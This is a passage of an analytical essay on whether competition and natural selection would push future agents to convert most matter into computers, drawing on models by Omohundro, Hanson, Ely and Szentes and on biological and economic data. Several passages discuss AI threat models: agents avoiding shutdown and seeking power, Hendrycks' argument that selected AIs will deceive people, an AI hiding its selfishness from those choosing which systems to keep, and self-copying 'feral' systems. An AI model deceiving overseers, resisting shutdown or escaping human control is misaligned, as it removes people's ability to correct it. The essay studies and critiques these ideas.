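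Omohundro (2007) comes closer to Moravec's conclusion in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a drive for efficiency leads to atomically precise structures, reversible computing and the "virtualization of the physical", which presumably means simulating things instead of building them.

Yet Omohundro's own theory of how a rational agent divides its resources gives a reason to stop short of converting everything. Under the "resource balance principle" in the Stanford talk, the agent should shift resources between its parts until a little more of anything would bring the same benefit everywhere. An animal with oversized lungs and a small heart, for instance, would do better with less lung and more heart. Suppose that an agent's success is proportional to

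xᵃ(1 − x)¹⁻ᵃ,

where x is the fraction of its matter in computers, the rest is in things such as collectors, factories and defences, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The best choice is x = a. If a is 0.7, the agent should make 70 per cent of its matter into computers whether it holds a tonne or a planet. The fraction approaches 1 only if a does, which means that the other things have almost stopped mattering.

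Philosophers have also questioned whether agents will pursue whatever is useful to them. In the best-known statement of the idea, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Nick Bostrom holds that some things would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad disputes the inference. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An agent can also want some of a thing without wanting as much as possible. Thorstad is addressing the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity, but the objection also applies to computing, since an agent that finds extra computing useful may still not be willing to turn a forest into computers.

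Thorstad offers some weak evidence that AI systems would recognise such limits. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which suggests it understood what was wrong with the plan. It is much harder to infer from a conversation how a more capable system would act with real resources at stake.

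Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the general idea in 2021. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can either switch off, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose among three others. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals might treat each of the four states as equally likely to be its favourite. Carrying on is then the better choice three times out of four.

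Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. With a thousand of these, the same reasoning makes sheep-counting the best choice 99.7 per cent of the time. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are so alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do. Separately, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which avoid being switched off would go on to gather resources at others' expense.

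The philosopher Gallow examined an agent with randomly chosen desires and found much less convergence than Bostrom did. Tarsney defends part of Bostrom's idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer a larger set of options in certain well-defined cases, but also that no measure of power can rank every pair of options for them.

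Tarsney's proof uses a choice like the following, in which the more powerful option depends on what the agent wants. There are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of any one to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that fears one outcome and likes the rest equally should rule out the bad one, because raising the chance of another would still leave about an 8 per cent chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its chance to 25 per cent, because ruling out another would raise it only to about 11 per cent.

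The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, which is attractive to almost any agent that maximises the expected value of its goals. In a world of many rivals, seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want, so Tarsney thinks the idea may predict relatively little there. This is a problem for the claim about competition, because the argument from usefulness is strongest for an agent close to becoming a singleton and weakest in the crowded world that Moravec described. The argument still gives most agents a reason to want more computing, since acquiring a little more carries little risk, but it doesn't show that they would want to convert nearly all matter into computers.

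### Paying the rent

Competition can change what agents are like even if none of them wants the result. In Moravec's imagined economy, programs and copied human minds trade their work for memory and computing time. Some turn untouched matter into hardware. Any that earn too little to cover their needs shrink, disappear or merge with others, much as companies do now.

A copied human mind would struggle there. Moravec estimates that its simulated body and surroundings take up a thousand times as much storage as the mind itself, and the mind has to pay for all of that storage. So it first drops most of the simulation and later replaces some of its ways of thinking with programs bought from AIs. Each purchase makes sense at the time, but the mind ends up with little that is human.

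Omohundro describes a similar pressure on decision-making. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and a rival can profit by selling them the trips. But markets and evolution correct only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. A firm whose computers use ten times the minimum possible energy is safe as long as its competitors' computers do too.

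Markets therefore give a good reason to expect wasteful uses of matter to disappear, but a weaker reason to expect computers to replace everything else. Artists in Moravec's economy bring in no physical resources but can sell their work because some customers like it, and customers who like forests could pay for them in the same way.

### A small advantage over a long time

Selection needs neither preferences nor customers. Suppose that a population contains two types of agent, and that the type that computes more grows s faster each year, where s is the difference between the two growth rates. If x is the share of the faster type, then

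x / (1 − x) = (x₀ / (1 − x₀)) × e^(st),

where x₀ is its share at the start and t is the time in years. A type that starts as one in a million and grows one percentage point a year faster reaches half the total when e^(0.01t) is about a million, which takes about 1,400 years. It needs only another 460 years to reach 99 per cent.

| Extra growth per year | Years to reach half from one in a million | Years to reach half from one in a trillion |
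|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 13,800 | 27,600 |
| 1 percentage point | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 10 percentage points | 140 | 280 |

Starting out a million times rarer only doubles the time the faster-growing type takes to take over, while having a tenth of the growth advantage makes it ten times longer. The growth rates enter the formula only through their difference, so the time is the same whether the two types grow at 2 and 3 per cent or shrink at 3 and 2 per cent.

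In practice the agents would have to shrink, or at least stop growing, because 1,400 years of growth at 2 per cent would multiply a population about a trillionfold. Because the frontier adds less each year, the faster-growing type could keep gaining only at the expense of the slower one. If the slower type can defend what it holds, the difference in growth disappears and both keep their shares. The premise that agents compete for resources must therefore mean that they can lose resources they already own, which is a stronger claim than that resources are limited.

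The trait also has to survive copying. Suppose that a fraction u of the heavy computers switches to the ordinary type each year. The heavy computers' share then settles at

1 − u/s

if u is less than s, and falls to nothing otherwise. With an advantage of 1 per cent a year, losing 0.2 per cent a year leaves them with 80 per cent of the total, and losing 1 per cent or more wipes them out.

Software can be copied almost perfectly, so accidental changes may matter little compared with deliberate redesign. Omohundro argues that agents will try to keep their goals unchanged, because a successor with different goals would work against the present ones. This would help traits persist, but the agent would be protecting only its final goal, and it would still redesign its successors to compute less if that served the goal better.

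Of the three mechanisms, selection supports the strongest conclusion, because it can produce an outcome that goes against what nearly every agent wants. It also requires the most conditions to hold, and for the longest time. The advantage has to last for centuries, the trait has to be passed down reliably, and winners have to be able to displace losers.

### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) combines a market with selection in one model. Profit-maximising firms use machines and electricity to make consumption goods and new machines. The supply of electricity is fixed, and people decide how much each machine gets. Each machine lasts one period and runs software that people cannot edit. The software determines how the machine divides its output between consumption goods and new machines, and the machine copies it into every machine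 it builds.

Suppose, for illustration, that H machines sharing the available electricity produce 4H/(1 + H) units of output per period, and that replacing each machine takes one unit per period. People consume the most when H is 1, because output is 2 and only one unit goes to replacement. When H is 3, output is 3 and replacing the machines uses all of it, so people get nothing. The limited electricity stops the number of machines from going any higher.

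In the best outcome, each machine builds exactly one replacement. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines that build slightly more than one. If buyers can read the software, the price of these machines can be zero, so firms make no profit from building them and give them less electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that the best outcome can then last. If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The machines that build more copies then multiply, and the only stable outcome is the one in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

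Even when buyers can estimate how many copies a machine built, the only stable outcome is again zero consumption if their estimates have any error, however small. A machine that builds 1 + δ copies has an advantage of δ, while the chance that its output looks suspicious falls faster than δ as δ gets smaller. Some small deviation is therefore always advantageous.

The result describes where the economy ends up, but getting there could be very slow. Suppose that the estimates are never wrong by more than 10 per cent and that larger errors are less likely, with the probability falling linearly to zero. A machine that builds 1.01 copies then looks suspicious 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers scrapped all its copies whenever it did, its descendants would increase by about 0.5 per cent per generation and grow from one in a million machines to half the total in about 2,800 generations. If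 the estimates are never wrong by more than 1 per cent, the most successful deviants build only 1.0001 copies, and the same takeover needs about 276,000 generations. If machines last five years, that is more than a million years for a change of one part in ten thousand in the number of copies built. Better monitoring doesn't restore stability in the model, but it could greatly delay the takeover.

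The model's result also does not depend on how well the machines compute. They crowd out consumption because they copy themselves, and would do so even if their software were as simple as a thermostat's. The model supports the idea that hardware could spread far beyond what anyone wants, but it does not show that the hardware would be good at computing.

### Wild or domesticated?

Every version of the argument from selection assumes that agents inherit traits roughly as animals do. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because they vary, some are better at getting people to adopt and copy them, and later systems keep features of earlier ones. Hendrycks expects firms and governments to adopt whichever agents work best against their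 rivals, and to hand them more and more decisions. He thinks those agents will tend to deceive people and seek power.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats this argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands an AI's influence at people's expense, regardless of what the AI intends. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs is selfish by this definition.

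In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders have produced meek, obedient animals by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think that AI development resembles domestication, because people decide which systems to build, copy and retire. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI, but the breeders choose which traits spread.

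Competition between AI developers does not necessarily make AI less safe. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for customers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its developers understand less about how it works, but they reply that farmers bred crops successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

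Hendrycks could respond that a clever AI would hide its selfishness from the people choosing which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich say that this response assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection works against an account in which selection alone creates selfish AI. It is weaker if selfishness first arises some other way, such as through a fault in training, because selection could then preserve that selfishness.

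Whether AI systems become selfish matters less for the claim about computing, though. Boudry and Friederich mention that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Cattle spread without being ruthless, because people wanted beef and milk, and people could want computing in the same way. Domestication changes where the process stops, since farmers stop adding cattle when another one isn't worth its feed. AI systems under human control would likewise spread until more computing was no longer worth its cost to their owners.

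Ideas also pass between AI developers much more freely than genes pass between species. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing mixes the lines of descent and makes natural selection a poorer description of AI development. Borrowing may still speed up the spread of heavy computing, because if one firm succeeds by using more of it, its rivals can copy the strategy within a year or two without any of them having to go out of business.

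Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous in one case, where the systems begin to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. They compare such systems to animals gone feral. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will at first decide which systems get computing resources, and therefore which lines grow. The paper then models what might follow as AI systems design their own successors, replacing random mutation with a directed search through possible programs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing systems from the inheritance of learned improvements and from agents' choices about where to search for better designs.

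Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would have much influence on such systems, because a superintelligent AI would plan its own development. That is plausible for a single AI with no rivals. But if a hundred agents each plan their successors carefully and one plans for the fastest growth, its descendants still come to outnumber the rest, by the same formula as before. Planning would prevent this only if the other ninety-nine foresaw it and could act together to stop it.

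## Would selection reward computing or something else?

Selection fills the world with computers only if agents that compute more also grow faster. Computing can speed growth by finding better designs and plans. But growth also requires gathering energy, mining matter and building things, and the resources an agent puts into computers are not available for those jobs.

The formula that illustrated Omohundro's resource balance principle can also show, with invented numbers, which share selection would favour. Suppose that an agent with a share c of its resources in computing grows at a rate proportional to

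cᵃ(1 − c)¹⁻ᵃ,

where a measures how much growth depends on computing. The best share is again a, but no agent needs to work this out, because agents that happen to be near the best share outgrow the others. The table assumes that a is 0.3 and that the best agents grow by 2 per cent a year.

| Share in computing | Growth per year | Years for the 30 per cent type to go from one in a million to half, against this type |
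|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.72% | 4,800 |
| 30% | 2.00% | – |
| 35% | 1.99% | 120,000 |
| 50% | 1.84% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 0.71% | 1,100 |
| 99% | 0.15% | 750 |

An agent with 90 per cent of its resources in computers does three times as much computing as an agent of the same size with 30 per cent, but grows about a third as fast, so selection would eliminate it fairly quickly. Selection between agents with 30 and 35 per cent would be very weak, so agents could differ by that much for a very long time.

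### When would nearly everything go into computing?

In this formula, 1 per cent more computing raises growth by *a* per cent, and 1 per cent more of everything else raises it by 1 − *a* per cent. Selection would favour a 99 per cent share for computing only if 1 per cent more mines, factories, collectors and defences raised growth by just 0.01 per cent. A firm that sold computing and bought everything else might come close to that, but the population as a whole would not, because the firm's suppliers would still need the mines and factories.

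Better computers would not raise the best share either. If computers did 25 times as much with the same resources, which is about the most that ordinary transistors seem likely to gain, growth would be about 2.6 times as fast for every value of c, so the best value would still be 30 per cent.

That changes if computing can replace physical capital, such as collectors and factories, more easily or less easily than the formula assumes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers shift towards one input when it becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another. If the best split starts at half and half and computers then become A times as productive, the new best split is

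c / (1 − c) = A^(σ − 1).

| Can computing replace physical capital? | σ | Best share in computing after a 25-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 4% |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 17% |
| As in the first formula | 1 | 50% |
| Easily | 2 | 96% |

If every factory needs a fixed amount of computing, better computers let an agent run each one with a smaller computer and put the resources it saves into more factories. Progress in computing then reduces the share of resources in computers. That share approaches 1 only if σ is above 1 and stays there as computers replace everything else.

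Physical limits make it doubtful that selection would always reward more computing. Better design might raise the fraction of light a solar panel converts from a fifth to nearly all, so computing spent on design could replace up to four panels in five. After that, more computing adds nothing, because no panel can collect more light than falls on it.

The share of an agent's resources that goes to computing can differ from the share of its mass that is computers. For example, a film radiator at 300 kelvin weighs less than a thousandth as much as the Vera Rubin racks it could cool. An agent could therefore spend most of its energy and effort on other things and still have most of its mass in computers.

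### The race at the frontier

Where matter is still unclaimed, an agent can grow by reaching it first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who send "seeds" to stars or other resource-rich places, called oases. Each seed that lands builds a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. In the model, all colonists have the same technology, which has stopped improving.

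The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. Suppose a colony can afford 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so that G is 2. It could launch earlier or aim further and still replace itself, and its descendants would pull ahead of the rest. Selection therefore pushes G down to 1 at the leading edge, where on average a single seed from each launch survives. Colonies there use everything beyond bare replacement to go faster.

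Colonies also devote far more resources to making tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year and one seed in 1,000 survives, halving the risk raises survival to one in √1,000, or about one in 32. A colony would therefore use up to 32 times as many resources to make each tougher seed. By the same rule, Hanson calculates that a million seeds that are twice as tough are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

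Computing matters in this race because, as oases fill up, seeds devote more resources to finding out which ones are still free. Seeds also need their computers to be light, because a kilogram moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, as much as 28 megatons of TNT. An agent therefore has a strong reason to put as much computing and memory as it can into each kilogram it launches. Selection at the frontier could thus favour very dense computers while leaving almost all matter unconverted. Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

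Hanson does not estimate how much of the commons would burn. With perfect efficiency, the Sun's output could bring a million one-tonne seeds to 90 per cent of the speed of light in 0.3 seconds. Reaching 99 per cent would take 4.7 times as much energy and make them 10 per cent faster. A race for speed alone might therefore use very little of what a star can supply. Competitors would burn most of it only if they raced to send the most seeds, or if the seeds had to carry a lot of fuel for stopping. Selection also needs many generations to work, and there would be few generations if a seed could cross a galaxy in one or two hops.

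### Life behind the frontier

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes how such colonists might live in a million years. Life at the edge would be as hard as it is for most wild animals, with little to spare for anything that did not speed up growth or travel, and the race would not produce "solar-system-sized Matrioshka Brains". Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

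Colonists who fall behind find the best oases taken. They send more seeds over shorter distances and devote more resources to watching, manoeuvring and fighting. If they all kept trying to reach the frontier, they would leave mostly empty oases behind them. But if a few stayed at each oasis, or even at only a few rare ones, the region would soon fill up.

Most territory ends up behind the frontier. If settlement has spread 50,000 light-years in every direction and the frontier is 1,000 light-years thick, the frontier contains only 6 per cent of the settled volume. Moravec's argument for intensive use fits the other 94 per cent better, because settlers with no empty territory nearby can grow only by using what they hold more intensively.

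Hanson's assumptions also weaken Moravec's argument. A moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, so the first settlers to stay can keep it indefinitely. Hanson expects it to be somewhat arbitrary which types of settler stay at which oasis. An owner who prefers forests to computers would not lose the oasis to a neighbour who computes more. (Patient colonists with other values might even keep up at the frontier.) Selection for computing would then have to act inside an oasis, among agents that can take resources from each other, and Hanson leaves that local selection out of the analysis.

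### When armour beats thinking

Hanson thinks that long-distance weapons might be affordable, although they would destroy an oasis without capturing its resources. A one-kilogram pellet at half the speed of light carries 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about three megatons of TNT. If a sensor can spot the pellet at distance D, and the pellet travels at speed v, the target has a warning of

D/v − D/c,

where c is here the speed of light. At a distance of 150 million kilometres, that is 500 seconds for a pellet at half the speed of light and 5 seconds for one at 99 per cent. A sensor with ten times the range gives ten times the warning. Once a computer can work out the pellet's path in a fraction of a second, a thousand times more computing adds almost nothing.

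The target then needs energy to get out of the way. With 500 seconds' warning, a 1,000-tonne station could move a kilometre using as little as 2 million joules, about the energy in 60 millilitres of petrol. A computer with the mass and width of the Earth would need at least 1.9 × 10³³ joules to move by its own width in the same time, about two months of the Sun's output. Small, scattered machines with good sensors therefore have an advantage against this kind of weapon. An attacker could also shade a computer's solar collectors, which would stop an agent that had put all its resources into processors but not one with stored energy.

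Thinking matters more when each side is trying to outguess the other, for example by using decoys or breaking into the enemy's software. Success then depends on being better than the rival, so both sides may keep adding computers even though the additions cancel out.

Another invented model shows how far this could go. Two equal agents fight over everything they both own. Each puts a share of its resources into fighting, and the winner takes whatever the two have not spent. If one side spends q times as much as the other, its odds of winning are qʳ, where r measures how decisive a lead is. When each side makes its best reply to the other, both spend

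r / (1 + r)

of what they have. That is half if r is 1, and 90 per cent if r is 9, when a 10 per cent lead in spending gives odds of more than 2 to 1. War can therefore draw in nearly everything, but the resources go into whatever wins, which might be armour or fuel. Where defence is as strong as Hanson supposes, a lead matters little and r is small.

### Diminishing returns to thinking

Extra computing brings diminishing returns on many problems. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that halving the spacing of the model's grid halves the starting error. The model then has eight times as many grid cells and needs twice as many time steps, so each halving takes 16 times the computing and extends the forecast by two days. A million times more computing adds about ten days, and only if sensors supply measurements as detailed as the grid.

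Planning has a similar problem. If a planner has 30 options at each step and checks every possible sequence, a million times more computing would let it look only four steps further ahead. Methods that skip most of the sequences do much better, but they don't remove the problem altogether.

If growth depends on the logarithm of computing, the best share falls as agents get better at it. Let growth be proportional to

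(1 − c) × ln(Kc),

where K is the amount of computing the agent could do if it converted everything, in units of the least amount that helps at all. The best share is about 16 per cent when K is a thousand, 8 per cent when it is a million and 4 per cent when it is a trillion.

Returns may not fall this smoothly. For example, a discovery that made reversible computers practical could be worth far more than all the routine planning an agent had done before. But Hanson assumes that agents will have already explored most possible designs, which would leave few such discoveries to make.

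Even where more computing helps, denser computing may not, because signal delay often matters little. A robot arm that needs new instructions every millisecond can get them from a computer up to 150 kilometres away. In the 500 seconds before the slower pellet hits, a signal could cross 150 million kilometres. A colony choosing where to send seeds has years to decide. Close combat favours compact machines, but for much other work an agent could add computers without packing them tightly.

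### Does selection favour greater energy flow?

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, the biophysicist Alfred Lotka (1922) argued that natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through living things. Organisms that capture more energy and use it to survive and reproduce will spread. If some energy is still untapped, they raise the total flow as well as their own share. Faster turnover can also increase the flow. In Lotka's example, farmers who doubled how fast their crops grew and harvested twice a year could feed twice as many people from the same standing crop.

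Lotka argued that selection increases the flow of energy only while unused energy and suitable matter remain. When energy is scarce, the advantage goes to the organism that uses it most economically. Lotka wrote that selection makes the flow as large as the system's constraints allow, but left open what that qualification meant. *What did Lotka really say?* adds that Lotka meant available energy, the part that can do work.

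Two later versions are more specific about what selection maximises. Leigh Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution*, proposed that it maximises the energy organisms use for growth and reproduction. The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton concluded in 1955 that systems under competition run at the speed that gives the most useful power, and that about half the energy is wasted at that speed. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, explain this with a basket of rocks that pulls up a basket of coal over a pulley. A heavy load of coal rises slowly, and a light one rises quickly but delivers little. If the coal weighs a fraction q as much as the rocks and the speed is proportional to the difference in weight, the useful power is proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half.

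Scientists disagree about how well established the maximum power principle is. In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Luís Bettencourt says that it must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (2015) reports that no derivation has won wide agreement. The laws of physics require every organism to have energy, but they don't guarantee that the organism that captures the most energy will leave the most descendants, since it may use more energy in capturing it than it gains.

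The evidence is also indirect. Hall and McWhirter, who support the principle, concede that Odum never really tested it. They cite a survey of a forest in Puerto Rico, where the energy that plants kept after respiration peaked at middle elevations, as the surveyors had predicted. But sunlight and respiration both fall with elevation there, which could produce a peak without selection maximising anything. *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production* comes closer to a test. Three competing species, including the microalga *Tisochrysis*, all evolved greater total volume through larger cells or denser populations, without losing maximum growth rate.

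Under Lotka's principle, selection favours agents that collect unclaimed energy, and it favours computing to the extent that computing helps them do so. The principle does not determine how they use the energy. Once a swarm of collectors captures all of a star's light, the energy flow is the same whether the swarm runs computers, greenhouses or heaters. Selection then depends mostly on how efficiently agents use energy to survive and grow, so it favours more operations per joule only if the operations help them do that.

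### Does thermodynamics favour intelligence?

Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, makes a stronger claim. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous Jezos and bayeslord (2022) write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They see evolution as a special case of this tendency, and intelligence as a faster form of it that finds patterns useful for getting resources. They conclude that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored".

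The allocation model already covers the ordinary claim that selection favours intelligence because it helps organisms find resources. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds an appeal to physics, based on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. That work starts from a theorem about matter that is driven by an outside force while in contact with a heat bath. A process that releases heat Q into the bath is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its reverse, so one that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely.

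That compares a process only with its own reversal. To compare two different outcomes, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived an approximate formula with four terms. An outcome is likelier if

- more microscopic arrangements produce it;
- it is easier to reverse, because a low barrier between two states speeds travel in both directions;
- reaching it releases more heat on average;
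- the heat released varies less from one occasion to the next.

Greater heat release therefore makes an outcome more likely only if the other terms are equal. Suppose one outcome releases 20 kT more heat than another, but its reversal is e³⁰ times less likely. The first outcome is then about 22,000 times less likely to occur. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the same objection and describes the theory as still somewhat controversial.

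*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, accepts England's derivation but doubts that it can predict much. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, so the heat term gives the tree no clear advantage. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but nearer the Sun, and takes in roughly as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. The difference between the two planets is in the formula's other terms, which nobody can calculate without studying the chemistry in detail. The formula also assumes an outside source of energy, which the universe as a whole does not seem to have.

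A dark rock that absorbs a kilowatt of sunlight gives off a kilowatt of heat, and so does a data centre that runs on a kilowatt of sunlight. A preference for releasing heat therefore does not favour one over the other. It also does not favour more efficient computers, because a machine that gets a thousand times as many operations from each joule still releases a kilowatt of heat when it runs on a kilowatt.

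Living things do not always work better when they release more heat, either. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and is fuelled by the molecule ATP. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre, the heat released kept rising, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell. Their model of a biological clock also had its most regular rhythm at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

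## What do animals, data centres and the sky show?

Brains are the closest natural equivalent to an agent's computers, and selection has acted on them for more than 500 million years. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports that a fly's light-sensing cells need a lot of extra energy to gather and pass on even slightly more information. If computing is worth its energy only up to a point, brains should shrink where food is scarce or thinking is less useful.

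### Brains and eyes when food is scarce

*Myotragus*, an extinct relative of the goat that lived on a Mediterranean island, had a brain half the size of that of similar animals with the same body weight. *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* lists other island dwarfs with relatively small brains, including two hippopotamus species from Madagascar and *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from the Indonesian island of Flores.

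Natural selection can act on a modest energy saving. Suppose a brain uses 6 per cent of an animal's energy, so a brain half the size would free 3 per cent. If that saving let the animal raise 1 per cent more young per generation, small-brained animals would grow from one in a thousand to half the population in about 690 generations, or roughly 2,800 years if a generation lasts four years.

Islands usually have fewer predators as well as less food, so these cases don't show whether brains shrank because energy became scarcer or because there were fewer predators to outwit. The human case, *Homo floresiensis*, is also uncertain. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* finds that its brain could have shrunk in line with other primates if the species weighed 16 to 24 kilograms and descended from an early, small-brained human. If it descended from an average *Homo erectus*,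 its brain size would fit that pattern only if it weighed about 16 kilograms.

Some island animals instead evolved larger brains for their size, including the dwarf foxes of California's Channel Islands. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* concludes that whether relative brain size rises or falls on islands depends on the species. It also notes that mammals' brains have generally grown over the past 66 million years, probably in large part because predators and prey had to keep outdoing each other. That growth fits the idea that competition can keep increasing computation even when rivals' gains cancel out.

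The best-known measurement of energy savings in cavefish comes from *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014), which compared cave and surface forms of the same species swimming at a fixed speed. Surface fish used more oxygen during the day, even when kept in constant darkness. Cave fish had no such rhythm, and used 27 per cent less energy when each form swam in its natural light conditions. Cavefish are a popular example of animals that save energy by losing eyes they cannot use, but this saving came from losing the rhythm, so it doesn't show how much energy an eye or a brain uses.

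Saving energy may still explain why cavefish lost their eyes, but *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* says that few studies have checked whether food in the caves is scarce. One experienced observer of the fish in their caves doubted that it was, though conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived.

A South American cavefish called *Eigenmannia* senses its surroundings with an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy to produce. Yet *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* found that cave dwellers produced stronger fields on average than fish living nearby on the surface. The paper infers that the cave fish have enough food and that their eyes probably disappeared through mutations that did no harm in the dark.

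### Most living matter has no neurons

The following census figures come from *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2*, which reprints them in a discussion of the carbon cycle.

| Group | Billions of tonnes of carbon | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 83% |
| Bacteria | 70 | 13% |
| Fungi | 12 | 2% |
| Archaea (single-celled, like bacteria) | 7 | 1% |
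| Protists (mostly single-celled) | 4 | 0.7% |
| Animals | 2 | 0.4% |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 0.04% |

Humans account for 0.06 billion tonnes, or about 0.01 per cent of living matter. Even if nervous tissue made up 2 per cent of all animal matter, a generous estimate, it would be less than one part in 10,000 of living matter. By this measure, the fraction of matter made into computers, *f*, is tiny after half a billion years of competition.

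*The sizes of life* finds that most biomass is in the smallest organisms, mainly bacteria and archaea, and in the largest, mainly plants of around ten tonnes. Selection has produced large amounts of both bacteria, which are simple and copy themselves quickly, and trees, which are mostly structures for holding leaves up to the light.

There are reasons not to apply this directly to artificial agents. Every cell processes some information with molecules, so counting neurons misses part of life's computing. A tree would gain little from planning better, because it can't move to find water. Each animal has to learn most of its skills for itself, while one artificial agent could copy what it learned to a million machines. Computing should therefore help artificial agents grow more than brains have helped animals grow.

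Humans make up a tiny share of living carbon but move a great deal of mass. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies mass by distance travelled, and finds that passenger cars move about as much each year as all life on Earth moves by its own efforts. Cargo ships move at least 2.5 times as much as the cars. People gained this ability largely by thinking and sharing what they learned, but they used it to build farms, roads and ships, and the brain is still 2 per cent of the body. Human dominance is therefore good evidence that computing helps a species grow, but rather poor evidence that a dominant species turns most of its matter into computers.

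### How much of the economy is computing?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated in *Energy demand from AI* that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and projects 950 for 2030, around 3 per cent of world electricity demand. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, has a slightly higher estimate for 2025 of nearly 2 per cent of electricity worldwide and 6 per cent in the United States, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

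The share is far smaller by mass. At the 2025 level of electricity use, data centre equipment would weigh about 370,000 tonnes if it all used as much power per kilogram as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, and 3.7 million tonnes if it used a tenth as much. People have made roughly a trillion tonnes of buildings, roads and machines, so computers in data centres are at most about four parts in a million of that mass.

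The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and will invest about 75 per cent more, or over $700 billion, in 2026. In October 2026, Fortune listed plans that total as much as $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone.

Computing capacity is growing faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computation per joule. The trade publication Enlit, citing IEA figures, reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If their machines became more efficient as fast as NVIDIA's recent racks have, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, their computing capacity roughly doubled.

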